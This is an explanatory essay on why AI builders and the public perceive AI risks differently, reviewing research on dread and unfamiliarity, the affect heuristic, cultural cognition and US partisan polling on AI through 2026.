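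| Correlation of perceived risk with | Averages, across 30 hazards | Individuals, typical hazard | Individuals, nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Desire to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

*Source: Slovic and colleagues.*

Averaging has this effect because each rating reflects both an opinion that most people share and the rater's own quirks. If the quirks are independent, averaging 95 people's ratings cuts the variance due to quirks to one ninety-fifth, so the average reflects almost only the shared opinion. The high correlations in the left-hand column help to explain why Americans in general fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but they are much less help in explaining why one American fears nuclear power more than another does.

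Builders and the public are judging the same technology, so the famous correlations, which come from averaged ratings of many hazards, are a poor guide to how much of their disagreement about AI dread could explain. The correlations for individuals may be too low, though, because people make careless errors and use rating scales differently, and because a characteristic can't explain disagreement about a hazard if everyone rates it the same way. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1982 study of nuclear power that deliberately recruited people with very different opinions, including environmentalists and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships from the averaged data reappeared across its 367 respondents. Opinions about AI also vary widely, so dread may still explain part of the gap between builders and the public.

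In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research comparing expert and lay judgments of risk and found little good evidence that experts judge it differently or more accurately. The expert group behind the 0.92 correlation had only 15 members, among them a geographer, a lawyer and an economist. They worked on risk professionally, but none of them could have been an expert on all 30 hazards, which ranged from surgery to mountain climbing. Rowe and Wright also pointed out that many of the studies ignored how experts often differ from the public in age, sex and education. Pew's AI experts raise the same problem, since three-quarters of them are men.

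Experts may also respond to dread. Sjöberg studied specialists in nuclear waste and found that they saw less risk than the public, but that much the same characteristics explained both groups' ratings. If experts do respond to dread, the original experts may have followed death statistics because most of the hazards were outside their fields and they had little other information.

Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AI because it was new and had no long record of deaths. Michael Siegrist and colleagues (2007) asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts to judge 20 uses of it, and the laypeople saw more risk. The laypeople's ratings depended on how dreadful a use seemed and how much they trusted government agencies. The experts' lower ratings can't have come from counting deaths. They may have reflected technical knowledge, familiarity, greater trust or even who employed the experts, since toxicologists'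 views of chemicals also differ by employer.

### Four AI hazards on the map

*Study Report*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, covers the largest set of AI worries recently rated by a single group. In October 2025, 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They didn't rate the concerns for dread or unfamiliarity, so the positions below are inferences from the wording of the nine scales.

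| Hazard | Dread | Unknown | Rank among 16 concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot errors | Low: most hurt one user at a time, and few kill | Medium: new, but users notice many of them | Not included |
| Job loss | Medium: rarely fatal, but it could hit many people at once and one worker can't stop it | Low to medium: machines have replaced workers for centuries | 4th |
| Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | Medium: rarely fatal, but one fake can mislead millions | High: new, and a person who falls for one doesn't notice | 1st, with other AI misinformation |
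| Loss of control | High: possibly fatal to everyone and impossible to reverse | High: nobody has experienced it, and researchers disagree about it | 7th (handing over more decisions to AI) and 13th (superintelligence) |

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything and could harm them, came near the bottom of the list of concerns. If dread worked for AI as it did for the original 30 hazards, people should have feared loss of control most, because it is in the same corner of the map as nuclear power. The exact ranks in the middle of the list are uncertain because many averages were close together, but people were clearly more concerned about misinformation than about superintelligence.

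One reason may be that many respondents doubted superintelligence would ever exist. Nuclear power stations already existed in the 1970s, so participants could rate nuclear power without first deciding whether it was real. Someone may find superintelligence terrifying but think it too unlikely to worry about. Average concern was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and in 2026 most Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

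The original method also needs changes to suit AI. Fischhoff and colleagues defined risk as the risk of dying and had participants rate severity by how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Even people who consider deepfakes and job loss very serious would rate them low on such questions. Researchers studying AI would also have to ask about loss of income, reputation and political freedom.

Travis M. ran a factor analysis and found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half the variation in the answers. This means that someone who worries about one AI harm tends to worry about the others. The result is compatible with the two-factor map because the analysis compared people, while the older studies compared hazards. To find out whether AI's harms differ in dread and unfamiliarity, researchers would need to have people rate each harm on both and then compare the harms.

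### How familiarity could affect builders

Builders work with AI every day and see how models fail, which errors recur and which ones a software update fixes. This familiarity should lower their scores on the unknown factor. Dread depends more on how many people a failure could hurt and whether anyone could stop it, so an engineer can learn a great deal about how a model works without dreading a catastrophe any less.

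As an invented example, suppose that perceived risk equals 0.7 times dread plus 0.2 times unfamiliarity, each rated from 1 to 7, and that experience lowers a builder's unfamiliarity by 2 points for both hazards.

| | Dread | Unfamiliarity: public | Unfamiliarity: builder | Perceived risk: public | Perceived risk: builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot errors | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Loss of control | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

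In the model, the builder's perceived risk falls by 18% for chatbot errors but by only 7% for loss of control. Builders could therefore be noticeably calmer than the public about everyday failures but nearly as worried about catastrophe. This would fit the surveys in which AI experts were more hopeful than the public but also gave higher odds of a major disaster. The experts also expected faster progress, which could explain those results too, so the surveys don't confirm the model.

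Experience can also make a hazard seem less understood. The original questionnaire asked separately whether science understands a risk and whether the people exposed to it do. A builder who learns that nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer may conclude that science knows less than outsiders assume. Familiarity with the product could then lower the builder's "unknown" score while doubt about the science raises it.

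Travis M.'s 2025 study offers weak evidence against a large effect of familiarity. It found no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were. Reading a longer description of each hazard, with examples, made no significant difference either. But only 10 of the 403 participants called themselves experts, and reading about AI is very different from building it.

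### Risks without a death toll

The experts of 1979 looked well informed because most of the 30 hazards had long records of deaths. Thousands of people died on the roads every year, so a rating of motor vehicles could be checked against the deaths. AI catastrophe has no such record, and we can infer little from a death toll of zero. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, three years without one would be 97% likely (0.99<sup>3</sup>). At 10% a year, they would still be 73% likely (0.9<sup>3</sup>), so three safe years are only weak evidence that the danger is the smaller one. A longer record would help only if the systems stayed much the same, and AI systems change every few months.

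Nuclear engineers had a similar problem with reactor meltdowns. They drew fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system might fail, and estimated a probability for each branch. The method depends on someone thinking of all the branches. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. People who saw the full tree put 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed three of the six main branches, that share should have risen to 47%, but people only about doubled it, and professional mechanics did almost as badly.

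Experts can also be too sure of estimates that go beyond their data. In another study that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

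A builder who estimates the chance of losing control of AI is in the same position as those engineers, but with less experience of comparable failures. The builder may know of routes to disaster that the public has never heard of, or of safeguards that make disaster less likely. But a builder's lower estimate lacks the kind of support that accident statistics gave the experts' view of motor vehicles. Some other AI hazards can be measured better. Banks and police can count losses from deepfake fraud, and hospitals can compare a chatbot's advice with what happened to the patient.

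## Feeling as a guide to risk: the affect heuristic

When a pollster asks how risky AI is, few people have figures to consult, but most have some feeling about AI. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging both the risk and the benefit of something from one overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who judges AI this way and finds it exciting will rate its dangers low even if they know nothing about them, and someone who dislikes it will doubt that it is useful.

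Psychologists proposed the affect heuristic to explain why risk and benefit move in opposite directions in people's ratings. People tend to see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and alcohol and food additives as dangerous and not very useful. In the world, however, risk and benefit often rise together. As Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, a very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless.

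*A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that this pattern was robust and depended on a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

Finucane and colleagues proposed that the feeling comes before the judgment. People attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things and consult those feelings when they need a quick judgment, because this is easier than listing pros and cons. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* calls such fast reactions "risk as feelings" and contrasts them with "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and evidence. Dread is one of these feelings, but the affect heuristic also covers liking.

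Another possible explanation is that people asked about risk weigh it against benefit and report the balance. A patient asked how risky X-rays are might think "not very, considering what they do for people" and give a low number. If many people answer like this, their risk and benefit ratings will move in opposite directions even if feelings play no part.

### Hurried students and one-sided texts

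Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling caused the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 activities and technologies to Australian society. For each rating, 28 students had 5.2 seconds and the other 26 had no time limit. Weighing risk against benefit takes more thought than consulting a feeling, so the researchers expected the hurried students to rely more on feeling and show a stronger inverse link.

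For each item, they calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 means the two ratings moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Item | Hurried students | Unhurried students |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Cars | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
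| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Bicycles | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Average of all 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

*Source: Finucane and colleagues.*

The link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For example, hurried students who thought alcohol was especially risky also tended to see little benefit in it, but the two opinions were almost unrelated among unhurried students.

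A second comparison was less clear. The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings across hazards, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were so extreme. The average correlation was −0.45 for hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The experiment supports the affect heuristic, but a sample of 54 students is too small to be conclusive.

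The second experiment tested whether changing people's judgment of risk would change their judgment of benefit, and vice versa. 219 students at the University of Oregon rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. (The paper also gives the number of students as 213, but the four groups add up to 219.) One group read arguments that the risk of all three was high, another that it was low, a third that the benefit was high and the fourth that it was low.

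The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and federal inspectors but did not argue for the benefits of nuclear electricity. After reading it, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as one would expect, but they also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text didn't discuss moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts. Both exceptions involved texts that played down benefits.

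The averages don't show how often this failed to happen. Each text was meant to change one rating, and it did so in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

This experiment shows that information about either risk or benefit can change judgments of the other, which a correlation couldn't show. It doesn't prove that feeling is responsible, because students who rated the net benefit of nuclear power could reasonably have raised their rating after learning that it was safer than they had thought. The effect of time pressure counts against that explanation, but it comes from the smaller of the two experiments.

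### Later tests

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British. They used the original texts and found the same inverse effect across the three technologies, except that texts describing benefits as low didn't change judged risk. The original result had also been weakest for those texts. Risk ratings were easier to shift than benefit ratings, and there was some evidence that the inverse link depended on people's mood at the time.

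Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling links judgments of risk and benefit, and that reasoning remains a plausible explanation. Some other studies they review come closer to testing feeling directly. Keller and colleagues (2006) found that photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's perceived risk, although the photographs may also have taught them how bad a flood can be. Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) found a stronger inverse link among people in a bad mood. At least one study, by Raue and colleagues (2019), did not find the same relationship.

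If people judge AI as they judged these older technologies, advertising could affect how dangerous they think it is. A company that promises cures for diseases might make its products seem safer without saying anything about safety. But a critic who argues that AI is useless probably wouldn't make it seem more dangerous.

### Risk and benefit ratings of AI

The most detailed test on AI comes from Germany. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the public there with 119 academic AI experts. The final version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. But most of the data come from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, according to Petrova (2026) in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

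The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. Each participant saw 15 of them, chosen at random, and rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall, which the researchers call "value". The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

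| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people's average risk and benefit ratings | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Share of the differences in value that risk and benefit explain | 82% | 55% |
| Change in value for each 10 points of extra benefit | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| Change in value for each 10 points of extra risk | −3.6 | −2.0 |

*Source: Brauner and colleagues.*

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI than others did usually saw less benefit in it. This tendency was much weaker among experts, so an expert who thought AI very useful might well think it risky too. Based on the squared correlations, differences in perceived risk account for about 41% of the differences in perceived benefit among the public, but only 9% among experts.

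The percentages in the second row show how well people's risk and benefit ratings predict their overall opinion (value). For the public, the two ratings account for 82% of the variation in that opinion, as one would expect if a single feeling lay behind all three answers. For experts, they account for 55%. The remaining variation could reflect other considerations, such as fairness, or careless answers.

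The last two rows compare people who gave the same rating for either risk or benefit but different ratings for the other. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk in the public's overall opinion, and about three times as much in the experts'. Both groups gave benefit similar weight, so the ratios differ mainly because experts gave risk less weight.

It is tempting to conclude that experts like AI more because they discount its risks, but the averages don't support this. Experts gave average ratings of 19.3 for risk, 15.3 for benefit and −4.0 for value, compared with 34.7, −5.2 and −19.7 among the public. If we put the experts' risk and benefit ratings into the equation that fits the public's answers, we get:

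value = −3.6 − 0.361 × 19.3 + 0.703 × 15.3 = +0.2

If experts had weighed risk and benefit as the public does, they would have rated AI slightly higher than they did. They were more favourable than the public because they saw less risk and more benefit. That hypothetical rating is 20 points above the public's average, with about 14 points coming from the difference in perceived benefit and 6 from the difference in perceived risk. Pew also found that experts and the public differed more over AI's benefits than over its harms.

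Some of the individual scenarios show where the groups parted.

| In 10 years, AI… | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 55 | 22 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 55 | 6 |
| can optimise itself | 30 | 43 | 58 | 12 |
| knows everything about me | 74 | 61 | 9 | −22 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 | −48 | −21 |
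| destroys humanity | 31 | 42 | −76 | −29 |

*Source: Brauner and colleagues.*

Experts rated 17 of the 71 scenarios as riskier than the public did, including biased AI and AI that knows everything about them. But only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so each expert average could be off by roughly 20 points. The gaps over self-driving cars and medical treatment are too large to be due to chance, but some smaller gaps may be.

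Experts probably considered likelihood as well as severity when they rated risk. They rated the destruction of humanity as much less risky to themselves than AI that knows everything about them, even though the destruction of humanity would kill them. They also considered it very unlikely.

The expert sample has other weaknesses. Brauner and colleagues emailed about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. More than half of the 119 respondents described themselves as "well-informed" or having "basic knowledge" rather than as experts. The 119 were also younger than the public sample, and 78% were men. They answered in English, while the public answered in German. Most of them lived in Germany, so many were probably using a second language, and the scale labels may have meant slightly different things to the two groups.

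### Why risk and benefit are less closely linked among experts

One explanation for the weaker link is that researchers may know that the ability that makes a system useful can also make it dangerous, and so rate both its benefits and its risks highly. This fits the experts' answers about AI that can optimise itself, which they saw as both risky and very beneficial. It also fits Bao, Calice and Brossard's finding that scientists were more likely than the public to see AI as both very risky and very beneficial.

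Or experts may play down risk because they like AI and have built careers on it. That would explain why risk counted for less in their overall opinions.

Both explanations are harder to support when we compare scenarios instead of people. Brauner and colleagues averaged each group's ratings for every scenario and found that risk and benefit correlated at −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for experts. In both groups, a scenario rated 10 points riskier was also rated about 5 points lower in value. If experts were better at keeping risk and benefit apart, the correlation should be weaker for them here too, and if they habitually discounted risk, their value ratings should have dropped less as risk rose. The affect heuristic may not be the only cause of these correlations, though, because some scenarios, such as the end of humanity, really are both dangerous and useless.

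A third possibility is that experts use the affect heuristic as much as anyone else but differ less in how they feel about AI. People who dislike AI rarely choose to study it. Suppose that each person's risk and benefit ratings depend equally on their feeling about AI, in opposite directions, and that each rating also contains some random error. The correlation between them is then:

r = −V / (V + E)

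V is the variance in feelings between people, and E is the variance of the errors. If E is 1 in both groups, a V of 1.78 gives the public's −0.64 and a V of 0.43 gives the experts' −0.30. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the experts' feelings would need to vary only about half as much as the public's. This would weaken the link between people without changing the link between scenarios, which matches the results. The researchers have published their data, so others could check whether the experts are more alike in their general attitude.

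Feeling could account for much of the gap between experts and the public even if it explains little of the disagreement among experts. If nearly all experts feel good about AI, they will tend as a group to see less risk and more benefit. But this could also be because they understand AI better, and we can't tell which is true from a survey taken at one time. A better test would be to give AI researchers new information about AI's benefits alone and see whether their risk ratings fell.

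The affect heuristic is less able to explain the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute collected. The most hopeful group gave the highest odds of a major AI-driven harm event, when it should have given the lowest if feeling had determined the answers.

The difference may arise because feeling influences quick ratings of AI more than it influences forecasts. The median member of the public in the German survey finished in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than 8 seconds for each of the 75 scenario ratings. That isn't much more than the hurried Australian students had, and Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful judgments. The institute asked for the probability of a defined event, which forces people to think about how it might happen and by when.

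## Values and group loyalty: cultural cognition

The affect heuristic can explain why people who dislike a technology also think it dangerous, but not why they dislike it. Researchers who study cultural cognition trace the dislike to values. They argue that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group, so an admirer of private enterprise and a critic of it may draw opposite conclusions from the same safety report. If this happens with AI, better information might not reduce the disagreement between builders and the public.

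### Two scales for measuring values

The idea behind cultural cognition comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people face more dangers than they can worry about and pick out the ones that support their view of how society should work. Someone who blames big business for inequality, for example, has a reason to take industrial pollution seriously. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote mainly about institutions and social movements and didn't provide a way to measure one person's values.

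Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed a way to do this by asking people how much they agree with statements on two scales. The hierarchy scale measures whether people think authority should follow social rank. Egalitarians accept and hierarchists reject its statement that begins "We need to dramatically reduce inequalities between the rich and the poor". The individualism scale measures whether people think individuals should look after themselves or society should look after everyone. One of its statements is that the government should limit people's choices for the good of society.

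Hierarchical individualists score high on both the hierarchy and individualism scales, and egalitarian communitarians score low on both. Kahan expects hierarchical individualists to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because admitting the danger would justify restrictions on businesses they admire. He expects egalitarian communitarians to readily believe it is dangerous, because they already blame commerce for inequality. People in both groups may reason this way without realizing it.

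### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test of cultural cognition because most people had no settled view of it. For *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan and his colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that about 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 90% still had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

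Some participants gave their opinion without any information, and others first read a balanced account of the possible risks and benefits. Reading the account made hierarchical individualists more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarian communitarians more likely to think the opposite.

This result surprised people who expected support for nanotechnology to grow as the public learned about it. Polls had shown that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, but Kahan's team found that these better-informed people also tended to be hierarchical individualists. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that technology enthusiasts tend to learn about new technologies before others do. AI builders may likewise have held values that favour technology before they learned how AI systems work.

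A second experiment tested whom people trust. The researchers attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional policy experts, and participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. Participants' opinions moved closer together when they saw experts with values like their own on both sides. If the same is true of AI, a start-up founder and a trade unionist giving the same warning would persuade different audiences.

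The team also varied which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Mentioning consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and egalitarians see more risk, while mentioning pollution monitoring did the reverse. The researchers hoped that a message about companies making money by cleaning up the environment would please everyone, but it didn't. Messages about protection from arsenic in groundwater or biological attacks even made nanotechnology seem riskier, apparently because people's anxiety about those threats spread to the technology. AI companies that promise to defend the public against engineered pathogens might also make AI seem riskier.

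### Science literacy and climate change

In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether people disagree about risks mainly because they don't understand the science. If so, those who understand it best should agree most. The researchers surveyed 1,540 American adults, who answered factual questions about physics and biology, solved 14 mathematical problems, and rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10.

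People who were less worried about climate change scored only slightly better than people who were more worried, averaging 12.6 correct answers out of 22 compared with 12.3, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*. Values made a far bigger difference. Egalitarian communitarians gave climate change an average risk rating of 7.4, while hierarchical individualists gave it 3.15.

The gap was wider among people with higher scores. Among egalitarian communitarians, concern rose with test scores (a correlation of 0.08), and among hierarchical individualists it fell (−0.12). These correlations are small, but we can estimate what they mean in points on the risk scale. Suppose ratings varied as much within each group as in the whole sample, where the standard deviation was 3.4. Moving from one standard deviation below the average test score to one above would change the ratings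 as follows:

- Egalitarian communitarians: 2 × 0.08 × 3.4 = +0.54
- Hierarchical individualists: 2 × −0.12 × 3.4 = −0.82

The gap would widen by about 1.4 points, a third of the average gap of 4.25. The people with the best scores were therefore the most divided, but most of the division existed regardless of score.

Kahan and colleagues think this is rational for the individual. One person's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over it. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose colleagues shun him for worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. People who are good with evidence may be better at finding reasons to agree with those around them. But a survey taken once can't show that this is why the gap widens.

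### Replications and prior beliefs

Later studies have supported the pattern better than the explanation for it. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics* (2017), Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found the pattern in other American survey data for issues such as climate change and human evolution, but little sign of it for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Greater knowledge may therefore go with wider division only once groups have taken opposing sides on an issue.

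Kahan's team also ran an experiment in which people interpreted a table of figures about gun control. The most numerate participants were the most likely to reach the conclusion that suited their politics. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans.

Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook argue that many experiments of this kind can't separate loyalty to a group from ordinary reasoning by people who start with different beliefs. For example, people who have read different newspapers for 20 years will reasonably trust different experts.

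Suppose an optimist and a sceptic both think there is a 50% chance that nanotechnology will do more good than harm. Each then reads one favourable article and one unfavourable one. The optimist remembers many false alarms about new technology. To the optimist, the favourable article is 4 times as likely to appear if nanotechnology is beneficial as if it is harmful, while the unfavourable one is only 1.25 times as likely to appear if it is harmful. The sceptic remembers many false assurances from companies and weighs the articles the other way round. Their odds that nanotechnology is beneficial become:

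- Optimist: 1 × 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 to 1, or 76%
- Sceptic: 1 × 1.25 ÷ 4 = 0.31 to 1, or 24%

Both have updated correctly, yet the same balanced information has made their views diverge. At least one of them must be wrong about how reliable such articles are, but neither is protecting a group. This could explain the nanotechnology results, at least in part.

### The white male effect

In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men in the United States saw less risk in a range of technological and environmental hazards than women or people of other races did. Most of this difference, which became known as the white male effect, came from about 30% of white men, who gave very low risk ratings. Kahan and Rejeski note that later research traced the effect to white men with strongly hierarchical and individualistic views.

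Kahan argues that these men have the most status to lose if society decides that industry is dangerous. Slovic has suggested more simply that white men see less risk because they more often control and profit from the technologies in question. Both explanations could apply to AI.

The gender gap among Pew's AI experts resembles the white male effect. Among both the experts and the public, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. Technical training evidently doesn't remove the difference.

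This may still be a different effect. Flynn and colleagues measured perceived risk, while Pew's question also covers benefits. Male and female experts may also work in different specialities or at different levels of seniority. If Kahan's explanation applied, the most relaxed male experts would be mainly hierarchical individualists, and male and female experts with the same values would give similar answers. To find out, someone would need to give AI researchers the two value scales.

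### Values and attitudes to AI

Matthew O'Shaughnessy, Daniel Schiff and colleagues (2023) came close to such a test in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* They surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students on an online master's course in computer science, many of whom worked in technology. Individualism and egalitarianism both helped to predict views on using and governing AI, as did general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. The technology workers supported using AI more than the public did, but were no more supportive of regulating it. The study doesn't show that balanced information divides people by their values, or that expertise widens that divide.

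Values can predict attitudes to AI without producing a partisan divide. In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The difference by age was larger, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 holding this view compared with 44% of those aged 65 or over.

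The same survey measured how much authority people thought science should have, including whether they trusted it to produce reliable knowledge and benefit society. This measures a broad outlook, as Kahan's scales do, but it isn't one of them.

| View of science's authority | AI is very or extremely risky for society | AI is very or extremely beneficial for society | Support research involving AI |
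|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53% | 18% | 50% |
| Moderate | 44% | 22% | 59% |
| High | 48% | 37% | 75% |

*Source: Eom and colleagues.*

People who trusted science were twice as likely to see large benefits in AI, but only slightly less likely to see large risks. This resembles the gap between experts and the public, which is also wider for benefits than for harms. AI researchers presumably trust science more than most people, which could explain some of their optimism.

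The Clearer Thinking survey from the same month, reported in Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, also found no significant difference between conservatives and progressives in overall concern. Conservatives worried slightly less about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), as cultural cognition would predict, since these concerns are closest to egalitarian values.

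The survey could easily have missed a modest political difference in overall concern, because the sample was small and the analysis included three overlapping measures of conservatism, which makes the effect of any one harder to detect. The similar result from the much larger Wisconsin survey is stronger evidence that there was little political division at the time.

Opinion on AI also looked less partisan than opinion on other industries. In 2025, the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, polled Americans about the environmental effects of several industries (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about all of them, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

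One reason may be that AI has no single cultural meaning. An individualist can admire AI as a triumph of private enterprise or fear it as a tool of government surveillance. An egalitarian can hope for cheap medical advice or worry about the power of a few rich companies. Which group becomes more afraid could depend on which of these images comes to dominate.

### Party divisions in 2026

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited about it (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the parties were equally concerned, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) found in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 7 points.

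People's basic values don't change that fast, so values alone can't explain the reversal. The change of government in January 2025 is a more likely cause. Views of regulation shifted similarly. In a spring 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats had previously been the less sceptical party on this question.

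Republicans and Democrats differ much less in their concern about AI than in their support for regulating it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, from the spring and summer. In both, the parties differed by 7 points or less on whether AI's effect on the country would be negative, but by more than 20 on whether the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither gap grew between the surveys. Someone who fears AI can also distrust regulators, and such people are probably more common among Republicans.

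In September, Democrats were also far more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar partisan gap over the pace of development in the AP-NORC poll later that month.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
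|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
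| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

*Sources: Anderson and Bishop; Eom and colleagues; Roser; Annenberg Public Policy Center; YouGov; Labow.*

The September figures may be an early sign of division, but they come from different questions. The 29% also counts only Republicans who answered "very serious", so it would leave out those who thought the risks somewhat serious.

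By then, party leaders had begun to make the issue partisan. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, reports that President Trump called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax, although polling that week found that 47% of Republicans opposed data centres. If Republicans take their cue from the president, their concern should fall over the following months while Democrats' concern holds steady or rises. Repeating the same poll question would test this.

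Republicans and Democrats still agreed on a lot in autumn 2026. Most people in both parties thought AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of each wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. The parties disagreed more about what to put at risk. Fortune reports that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries.

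Voters also saw neither party as the clear choice for people worried about AI. Registered voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll reported in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), and in the AP-NORC poll the largest group, 39%, trusted neither party. On climate change, by contrast, most Americans know which side each party is on.

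### Do professions have beliefs to protect?

Kahan's refinery worker keeps quiet about climate change because of colleagues rather than a political party. Engineers, safety researchers and investors also depend on their colleagues' respect, so they might protect shared beliefs about AI in the same way. An engineer who keeps predicting disaster could become unpopular at a company racing to release a product. A safety researcher who concludes that the danger is small could lose friends and a reason to do the job.

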